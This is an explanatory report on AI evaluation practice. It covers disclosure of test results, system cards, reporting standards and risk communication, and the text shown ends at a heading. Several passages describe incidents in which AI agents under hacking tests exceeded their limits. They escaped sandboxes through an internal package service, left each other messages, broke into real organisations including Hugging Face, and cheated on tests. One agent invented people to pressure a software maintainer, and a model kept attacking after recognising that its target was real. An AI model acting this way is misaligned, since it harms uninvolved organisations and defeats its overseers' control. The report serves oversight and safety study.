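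AI testing is usually compared with car safety testing. The US government crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards, and buyers can choose a safer car. Unlike crash test results, which don't help anyone cause a crash, a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help a hacker. Taylor (2026), who set up the US centre and now runs an AI company, still argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that safety benchmarks should be public and interpretable. Public benchmarks would suit many kinds of test, but for hacking and weapons, governments could safely publish an outline of the method, the overall result and its limits, and keep the tasks secret.

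Companies might tell a government less if they expected it to publish what it learned. This is a real concern while access is voluntary, because a company can respond to an embarrassing report by refusing the next test. AISI's experience suggests the problem is manageable. It has published jailbreaks of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, and both companies have kept giving it models, except when the White House asked them not to. But without a legal right of access, AISI still has a reason to leave out findings that would offend a company, and it may do so.

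## Incidents during testing and after release

An evaluation before release is partly a forecast. If the makers of Heron, the invented model, find that it misbehaves in 1% of simulated jobs, they expect a similar rate in real ones, and they can check this after release. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains why the forecast may be wrong. A model that answers 60% of a set of hacking questions correctly will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set, but it is unclear how far the ability carries over to other settings.

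In the summer of 2026, some AI models broke into the systems of real organisations while companies were testing the models' hacking skills on practice targets.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI meant to run its hacking tests in sandboxes without internet access, with each agent working alone. The agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that from July 8, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet, and also used it to leave each other messages. Between July 10 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of its servers. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

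Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. Three days later, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials, and on July 20 OpenAI connected this to the intrusion. It had missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, which responders traced to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded the package service, the security team found that they had also taken control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on July 7, but agents found a new way out the next day.

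OpenAI had relied on the sandbox for these tests and did not run the monitors of written reasoning that it used on many training runs. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Impossible tasks made the problem worse. The test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved any of 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but they kept attacking because they had read online that the scoring program also checked the method. OpenAI's own version of the program did not check the method, so it would presumably have counted cheating as success and overstated the models' skill.

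### One faulty test environment

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had attacked real organisations during capture-the-flag tests built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, and Anthropic believed this, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. Nobody was monitoring the runs live.

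In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. It gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In a second, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it. In a third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic was initially able to reach had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

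Other companies had used the same environment. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told it on July 29 about a similar case, in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website that shared its name with the fictional target. A week later, Meta disclosed another case. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters report, Meta said that Irregular's misconfiguration had given its model internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the other company's internal systems. The Meta case probably came to light because Irregular was already investigating its environment.

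Irregular described the Meta case as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and not a sandbox escape. Anthropic's four incidents, Meta's and one of OpenAI's all came from a single supplier's test environment. They show that models from three companies would attack a real target when a test gave them the chance, but not that the three companies' defences failed separately. In a letter to Meta, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's own containment and live monitoring, and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards, questions that a company still has to answer when a supplier runs the test.

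### AISI's own incident

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, as a real attacker would, and its prompt listed the simulated networks they could attack. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

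AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on July 28, three days after the activity began. Staff stopped the related tests and contained the incident within about an hour. Later that day AISI disabled all access to the models under test, according to Out-Law, a legal news service.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had also assumed that models with safety training didn't need instructions about what they could do online. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the permitted scope. The mistake can't fully explain the misbehaviour, which also occurred in runs with correct instructions.

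AISI announced three changes:

- Staff must justify internet access for each test, and finer network controls limit what an agent can reach.
- Monitors watch each test as it runs and can block actions outside its scope.
- Test designers assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the intended solution works.

On October 1 AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remained. By December it was again publishing results from its hardest cyber tests.

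### Why a safety test can be dangerous

A hacking test combines conditions that ordinary users rarely create together. The testers tell the model to attack something, give it a very hard task, switch off its safeguards, and often use a version whose abilities nobody yet knows. A model may therefore be more dangerous during its safety test than after its release. OpenAI built a new test of how often models compromise the infrastructure around them during a hacking exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

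Testers need to know how capable a model is to decide how strong its sandbox should be, but they have to test the model in a sandbox to find out. The safest response is to build the sandbox for a much stronger model than they expect. However, an agent without internet access may fail at a task that a real attacker could complete, so a low score is less reassuring. Testers can recover some realism by supplying local copies of tools and documentation.

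The incidents also undermine some of the statistics in test reports, such as the 95% bounds described earlier, which assume that runs are independent. In AISI's test, an agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. If agents share what they find, ten successful runs may reflect a single discovery that nine of them copied.

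### OpenAI's autumn pause

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began requiring monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they used tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

These defences partly failed on September 20. An agent being trained on a search task was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

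OpenAI's safety case for this training had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected the breach but did not stop it. OpenAI ended the run and then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until October 1.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes offline environments for training and testing. The company had its strongest models attack the new boundaries by trying to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should be separate. OpenAI's rules published in November also cover stopping a model. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a training job now stops automatically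 if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is far quicker than two and a half hours, but it doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem and give the order.

### Comparing forecasts with what happened

In its assessment of the four incidents, Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Its system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour, but it had never tried a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

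Anthropic then built such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This test would have exposed the problem before release, but no one had thought of it. Anthropic now runs tests of this kind before release, but expects that other gaps remain.

Developers can also correct a forecast through internal use, as OpenAI did with the long-running model it paused that summer. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of their sandbox, but OpenAI found that this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside it.

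The frequency of a predicted event largely determines whether anyone can check the forecast. Suppose Heron's makers predict that the model will delete files without permission in one of every 1,000 jobs. If they monitor a million jobs, they should find about 1,000 cases, and a much higher or lower number would show that the forecast was wrong. Now suppose they estimate a 1% chance of catastrophe per year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% if they were right and about 60% if the true risk were 5% per year. Ten years without one would therefore hardly help distinguish between the two estimates, and companies replace their models within months.

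A risk rating without a number, such as the "low" that Anthropic adopted in August, is even harder to check than a numerical one, because even a serious incident can't show that it was wrong. Warnings are also hard to check. If a test indicates dangerous abilities, the company adds strong safeguards in response, and no attack follows, the test may have been wrong or the safeguards may have worked.

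Nobody appears to have counted how many pre-release predictions companies have later checked. Most published checks follow an incident, so they overrepresent failed predictions.

### Missing cases and uncertain causes

Companies can keep incidents to themselves. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Google knew in July that its model had broken into real companies' systems in three cases, but disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google considered disclosure unnecessary because the model had caused no harm and stopped each time it recognised a real company. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI also delayed disclosing a case in which agents used a public wiki as a message board. The reporting laws described earlier may not cover such incidents, and OpenAI is now working on rules for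 disclosing them.

Incident databases have the same gaps and add errors of their own. The OECD, an international economic organisation, runs one that apparently lists the Meta incident twice. The AI-generated summary for *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions unauthorised changes to the other company's systems, while the one for *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred. Counting entries would therefore give two incidents, only one of them harmful.

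Calculating an incident rate also requires a count of the times when no incident occurred. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI found ten in 122, or about one in 12. These rates can't be compared directly because Anthropic's total covers every run in which Claude might have reached the internet, and most of them may have had no working connection. For ordinary use after release, outsiders usually have no total.

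A well-documented incident can still have several explanations. In July Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on the test setup, because Claude had repeatedly written that the targets were simulated. After experiments with the transcripts, it later concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When the researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

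People also disagree about how much to blame the task. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some critics weren't surprised that models told to hack had hacked real systems. The security expert Bruce Schneier judged from AISI's published prompts that the agents had clearly exceeded their assignment. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits the Hugging Face case if it means that the model acted far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than that it had malicious goals of its own.

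### Whether the incidents show failure or success

On one reading, the incidents show that evaluation failed. Weeks before Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations, audits had rated its level of misaligned behaviour as low. The testers created the conditions for the attacks, and one of Anthropic's incidents stayed hidden for about seven months.

The incidents can also be read as evidence that testing worked. They revealed dangerous behaviour mostly before it appeared in ordinary use, and companies changed their training and security in response. AISI's hacking test was a better test of Mythos 5's conduct than the audit designed for that purpose. OpenAI also seems to have improved at detection, which took 11 days in July and 15 minutes in September, although by then its staff knew what to look for.

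The first reading is right about prediction, and the second is partly right about detection, though much of the detection depended on OpenAI's openness. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and that search uncovered the fault in Irregular's environment. If OpenAI had not disclosed the attack, the companies might have kept using that environment for their next models.

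## Studies of what companies publish about their evaluations

Outsiders learned of most of the summer's incidents only because a company chose to describe them. They also depend on companies to publish ordinary test results, which mostly appear in system cards. Several research groups have counted what these documents include and leave out. Many of the missing details are simple facts, such as which settings the testers used or who paid them.

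### What a current system card contains

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has about 245 pages. Besides the long alignment assessment, it has 39 pages on the model's welfare and 31 on the tests required by the company's safety framework. Hacking was the main reason for withholding the model, but it gets only seven pages because Anthropic put most of the detail in a separate blog post. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published two months later, has 319 pages, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

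Chemical and biological weapons take up 13 pages of the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic describes attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, exercises in which biologists worked with it, and automated tests. Only two experts tested it on chemical weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the same area mainly through ten scored tests, all of them in biology, because OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe and uses them to judge the whole category. For each test, the card typically gives the number of questions, a comparison score, and an "indicative threshold", above which OpenAI treats the result as a warning. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests of whether a model could help novices make known threats, and on none of the four current tests of whether it could help experts create new ones. OpenAI is retiring the other two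 tests.

Google publishes its full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in shorter model cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 12 pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including a part on whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately did badly on them. Anthropic discusses deliberate underperformance in the alignment chapter of its Mythos Preview card instead. Google's report also has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, which has no chapter of its own in Anthropic's card.

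Scores from different companies' cards can't be compared directly. Anthropic tests versions of a model with and without refusal training and reports the highest score. In the four novice tests, OpenAI left Astra's refusal training in place and published both the raw score and a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. One company's model could therefore have a higher published score than another's without being more capable.

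Small details can change what a score means. In one test that OpenAI is retiring, the model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, and OpenAI did not tell it that only one would. Some earlier versions of the model inferred this from a setting on the test computer whose name contained "single_true". A reader who saw only the scores could not have known about this flaw.

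Companies also correct cards after publishing them. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after launch because it had misconfigured the test, and Anthropic removed a quotation from the Mythos Preview card because it had come from a different model. Anyone who cites a card should therefore give the date of the version they used.

A company can also release a model before publishing its model card. Google did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to publicly report its models' capabilities and limitations. Fortune (2025) reports that Google described a card as "forthcoming" on April 2 and still had not published one a week later.

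### What researchers find when they count

The largest count, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. It put results from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers into a common format and used a program to check which information was missing. Of the combinations of model and measurement, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Most lacked the limit on the length of the model's answers (95.6%) and the temperature (93.9%), which controls how random the answers are. No entry for a test of agents included the evaluation's plan or limits.

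For 98.2% of the model-and-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model and benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained about 17% of them. Several organisations had reported the same measurement in 181 groups, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of these, or just over half.

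The study probably overstates how much companies leave out. Much of its data comes from leaderboards, so a setting that a company printed in a technical report could still count as missing. The study also scores each benchmark's documentation against a list of 28 fields. The median score was 10.7%, but every entry left two of the fields blank, including one that the project had introduced itself. The 5% limit for disagreement also ignores chance, even though two more correct answers on a 30-question test raise the score by almost 7 points. The gap between developers and outsiders is harder to attribute to the study's methods, because it compares reports on the same models and benchmarks.

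*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked at context rather than settings. It scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 by hand on nine points, from 0 (no information) through 1 (minimal) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the evaluation covered (1.25), and lowest for the testers' access and resources (0.35) and how the testers were chosen and paid (0.15). No report got full marks on either of the last two. All seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and AISI scored zero on selection and pay, so outside evaluators were no more open about this than companies. METR's 2026 reviews do describe their terms in detail, and a repeat of the study might well produce better scores.

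Companies differ widely in what they publish about their evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared seven companies. It credited Anthropic with more than ten chemical and biological evaluations and rated its reporting of them highly detailed. It rated Google DeepMind's reporting moderately detailed and found no chemical or biological evaluations from DeepSeek. The institute's November update, which covers eight companies, notes that Anthropic ran its final tests on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released.

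The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores companies on 100 indicators covering the data, computing power, testing and use of their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the drop doesn't show that any particular company became more secretive. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

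Counts like these measure how much a company disclosed, not how safe its model is, so a company could score high while reporting that its model is dangerous. Staufer and colleagues would have given full marks for review to a report that said nobody had reviewed the evaluation and gave a justification. Disclosure helps outsiders find mistakes, but only if they read the documents and the company responds.

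A count also doesn't show how a company presents its results. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The institute's summary, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out that the card reports several ways in which safety got worse. AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The model had also become worse at handling the risk of self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in the model's input. The researchers object that Anthropic placed these results "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", though most scoring systems would give the company credit just for including them.

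This is one group's judgement of tone, and the summary gives the sevenfold increase without the underlying rates, so readers can't tell whether the rate rose from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%. Anyone could check Simula's other finding, that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results because these depend on Anthropic's internal tools, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. OpenAI and Google have similar practices. Anthropic disclosed more than either about contamination, though it had stopped giving some details.

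Simula also criticised a safeguard that made the model worse at some advanced tasks without notifying users. Anthropic had already replaced that safeguard in the card's June 11 revision, two days after launch, with one that passes the affected requests to an Opus model.

### Three proposed standards

Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card", a short account of the circumstances of an evaluation, which a company could include in its existing system card. STREAM, a standard that researchers from several organisations published in August 2025, covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risk. The Canadian guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, applies to evaluations of any kind. It comes from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the ministry that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

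| What to report | Audit Cards | STREAM | Canadian guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Goal, scope, and what would make the result out of date | The threat that the test relates to, with a sample question | The question asked and the kind of use it applies to |
| Method | Set-up, and how to interpret the scores | Number of questions, marking, and checks on the answer key | Measure, data, marking, and human checks on automated marking |
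| Model tested | Testers' access, safeguards, time and money | Exact version, safeguards and elicitation | Version, settings and prompts |
| Result | Limitations | Score, uncertainty and number of runs | Confidence interval and likely sources of error |
| Comparison | Not a separate item | Human scores, or the reason for having none | Other models' scores, to show whether the test is saturated |
| People | Testers' expertise, selection and pay, and any outside review | Qualifications of the markers and of the people who took the test | Conflicts of interest |
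| Conclusion | Assumptions, and reasons for the choices made | How the results led to the judgement about risk | Where the results may not apply |

Audit Cards adds the most on independence, and STREAM adds the most on how to get from a score to a judgement about danger. The Canadian guidance is less detailed than either, but it requires confidence intervals for almost all evaluations.

Nobody appears to have checked how far companies follow the Canadian guidance or whether they have adopted audit cards. There is some evidence on how closely their reports match STREAM. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on sample questions and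 on a full account of elicitation. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available, so other reports were probably worse. All three came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows what these companies reported without the standard but not whether it has since changed their reporting.

A standard could also make reporting worse if companies treated it as a checklist. They might fill in the items that are easy or flattering and then cite the number they completed. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches encourage gaming. For a similar reason, Reuel and colleagues chose not to give grades or rankings, and instead show which items are missing so that readers can judge for themselves.

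### One published result, item by item

One of the ten biology tests in the Astra card has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI gives Astra's score as 63.33%, or 90.00% if refusals count as correct, and treats the second figure as above its threshold of 80%. To interpret this result, a reader would want to know the following:

| Item | What OpenAI states | Missing from the written account of the test |
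|---|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra | Which saved version took the test |
| Safeguards | The model's refusal training was active, since it refused many questions | Whether the product's filters were also running |
| Attempts | Nothing | Number of runs, and a margin of error |
| Elicitation | A general statement that it tried several methods, such as different prompts, "where relevant" | What it tried on this test |
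| Human baseline | 80%, based on the experts' most common answer to each question | Number of experts, and how well a typical one did |
| Threshold | 80%, the same as the human baseline | Why a model should match the experts' combined answer before the result counts as a warning |
| Who ran it | OpenAI, using unpublished questions written with the firm Gryphon Scientific | Whether anyone outside checked the result |

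The missing baseline details matter because a group's most common answer is usually better than a typical member's answer. If five experts each got two thirds of the questions right, independently of one another, a majority of them would be right about 79% of the time. A threshold of 80% could therefore be well above a typical expert's score, and Astra's raw score of 63% could be close to that expert's score. OpenAI gives these details in the same card for a separate test of 322 virology questions. On that test, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the level the best fifth reached. Astra scored 55.8%.

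Counting refusals and deliberately limited answers as correct raises Astra's score from 38 of 60 questions (63.33%) to 54 (90%). Astra needed 48 correct answers to reach 80%, so at least 10 of those 16 added questions had to count as correct. It got 86% of the 44 questions it answered right. If it knew the other 16 equally well, it would have got about 14 of them right, for a total of 52, or roughly 87%. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is above the threshold is therefore plausible, but it depends on questions that Astra never properly answered. The margin of error is also large with only 60 questions. Even if Astra would have answered all 16 correctly, the 95% interval for its score would run from about 80% to 95%.

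Testing a version without refusal training would have avoided most of this uncertainty, and OpenAI did use such a version for the harder biology tests. It's also easy to state which safeguards were on. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, notes in the first paragraphs of its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

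OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as High in biology doesn't depend on this test, since Astra scored above the thresholds on two others without any adjustment for refusals. OpenAI also believes this test may be saturated and is considering retiring it.

### Keeping details from attackers and rivals

Companies, like governments, have good reasons to keep some details secret, since publishing them could help attackers or contaminate later tests. But these reasons justify few of the gaps that researchers have counted. Knowing the number of runs, the date of the model version or the number of experts behind a baseline would barely help an attacker. Testers can also publish useful results without revealing the dangerous part. AISI's jailbreak reports, for example, give the hours an attack took and how many requests it unlocked, but not the method. For a dangerous question set, ISED recommends describing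 how the testers wrote and checked the questions, with invented examples if necessary. It also suggests that testers keep a large part of each test set private. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, it has probably seen the public ones in training.

To address the remaining conflict, ISED proposes giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments and independent reviewers get more sensitive material under controls, and the developer is told about the vulnerabilities it needs to fix. The makers of Heron, the invented model, could publish that it solved 22 of 40 hacking tasks with its filter off, along with the 95% interval of about 40% to 69% and the number of times they ran each task. Reviewers would also get the tasks and the records of each run. The red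 team would send the three attacks that got past the filter to Heron's makers, and to a government tester if one had agreed to keep the attacks secure.

Publishing details of an evaluation can also help competitors, a problem ISED's post barely discusses. A company may have spent months building the tools that bring out a model's best performance, and data on its training and computing can reveal its plans. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for redacting much of the evidence in METR's November study. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive information of this kind. But a competitor would learn little from an answer-length limit or a confidence interval.

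With either kind of secret, the company usually decides what is too sensitive to publish, and it could apply the same label to results that are merely embarrassing. A public list of what it withheld, with a reason for each item, would make this harder. It would also help if a reviewer who had seen the withheld material could state whether it changes the conclusion, as METR's terms in November allowed. EU law already separates what a regulator receives from what the public can read, but the regulator's fuller copy benefits the public only if someone at the regulator has the time and skill to check it and can act on what they find.

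## How to report results to readers who are not specialists

A complete system card is of little use to people who can't interpret it, and many decisions about AI models rest with people who have never run a test. A legislator who is considering an audit law is unlikely to read 319 pages about one model. Readers also differ in what they have to decide:

| Reader | Decision | Likely question about a test result |
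|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Whether to require a test, an audit or a safeguard | Does this affect one model or the whole industry? |
| Official | Whether to accept a company's assessment or ask for more evidence | Does the evidence support the conclusion, and who checked it? |
| Buyer | Whether to use the model, for which tasks and with what protections | Could this happen on our systems? |
| Journalist | Whether the result is news, and how to describe it | Compared with what? |
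| User | What to trust the model with | Should I let it read my email? |

Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that a result is useful only if readers know what the testers did, what the result implies and what readers could do differently because of it.

### Facts boxes for medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drug trials in documents that run to hundreds of pages, while patients mostly see advertisements. In *The Drug Facts Box*, Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) describe a one-page summary they designed to fill the gap. Its main part is a table showing how many people had each outcome, good or bad, with the drug and without it. For Abilify as an add-on treatment for depression, the box shows that, compared with a placebo, an extra 11% of patients improved substantially and an extra 21% developed severe restlessness.

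The box uses absolute figures because, as with uplift, a ratio means little without the starting rate. An advertisement for Lipitor claimed that the drug cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half". Over four years the risk fell from 2.8% to 1.5%, so about 77 people would have to take the drug for one of them to avoid a stroke.

The two and their colleague Welch ran a randomised trial in which 231 adults saw drug advertisements either with a facts box or in the standard form. In the facts box group, 68% chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of the control group. HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers* describes a second trial, with 219 adults, on drugs that prevent heart disease. According to Dartmouth Medicine, 72% of the facts box group and 9% of the control group correctly identified how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, and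 65% of the control group overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

These effects are large, but the standard advertisements usually lacked the figures, so the table format itself may have contributed little. To test the format alone, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave 2,305 UK residents the same facts about antibiotics or flu vaccines, either in a table or in text. People who got the table understood more, but the difference was modest. A randomly chosen person from the table group would score higher than one from the text group about 61% of the time. Six weeks later, the table group remembered only slightly more. The table helped people at every level of education and numerical skill, but it changed neither their treatment decisions nor their trust in the information.

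The choice of facts probably matters more than the layout. A statement that a model breaks out of its test environment "far less often" than before would be just as vague in a table.

Regulators approve some drugs because they improve a measurement, such as cholesterol, even though that improvement may not lead to better health. Schwartz and Woloshin tested a short explanation of this in another trial, with 2,944 people. With the explanation, 71% chose a drug that reduced heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% without it. A benchmark score is also an indirect measure, and one sentence explaining this might help readers of a summary of AI test results too.

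### How people read words such as "unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, gives its probability words fixed numerical meanings. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand these words as the IPCC intends. They asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability that its writers had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each probability word.

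| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no numerical range, people's median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Putting a range beside the word separated the two medians, but the median for "very unlikely" was still well above the 10% limit. Double negatives in several of the "unlikely" sentences may explain part of this. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the data in *Never Say “Not”* and found that negative wording made people's estimates worse.

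*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger survey, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, that found the same general pattern. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University reports that the vast majority took one "very likely" statement to mean about 70%. Putting the numerical range beside the word helped in all the languages.

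Experts also disagree about what these words mean. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) compared the official scales of American and British intelligence bodies. "Unlikely" meant 20–45% on the American scale and 15–20% on the British one. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One possible reason is that even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche may seem high to a forecaster.

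Ho and colleagues also based new definitions of the probability words on how ordinary people use them. Readers' estimates then fell within the defined range roughly 40–50% of the time, compared with about a quarter for the IPCC's definitions. Better definitions therefore help, but at least half of the estimates still fall outside the range.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A company might avoid stating its uncertainty for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this fear is justified in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a range, and some saw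 it with a sentence saying it could be "somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The range made almost no difference to trust in the writers, but the vague sentence lowered it from 4.55 to 4.19.

The BBC experiment used a real story about unemployment rising from 3.8% to 3.9%. One version added a range of 3.7% to 4.1%, so an attentive reader could see that unemployment might not have risen. Among the 1,531 participants, those who saw the range considered the figure less certain than those who didn't, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

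*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same for COVID-19 statistics among 10,519 people in 12 countries. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, extended the result to projections. This is encouraging for AI because a risk rating is partly a forecast.

A company probably loses little trust by publishing a confidence interval. But readers may not pay much attention to its width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was did not change significantly. A summary should therefore also explain what the interval means, for example that two models may be equally good.

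These findings apply only partly to AI. Many of the figures came from official statisticians, who had no product to sell, and the ranges described how far off a number might be. In AI testing, the bigger doubt is often whether the test resembles real use. That doubt is hard to express as a range, so a company usually has to describe it in words, which lowered trust in the experiments. But van der Bles and colleagues also note that it is reasonable to trust a number less after learning it is uncertain. If a test is only weak evidence, a good summary should leave readers with limited trust in the result.

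### What "low risk" leaves out

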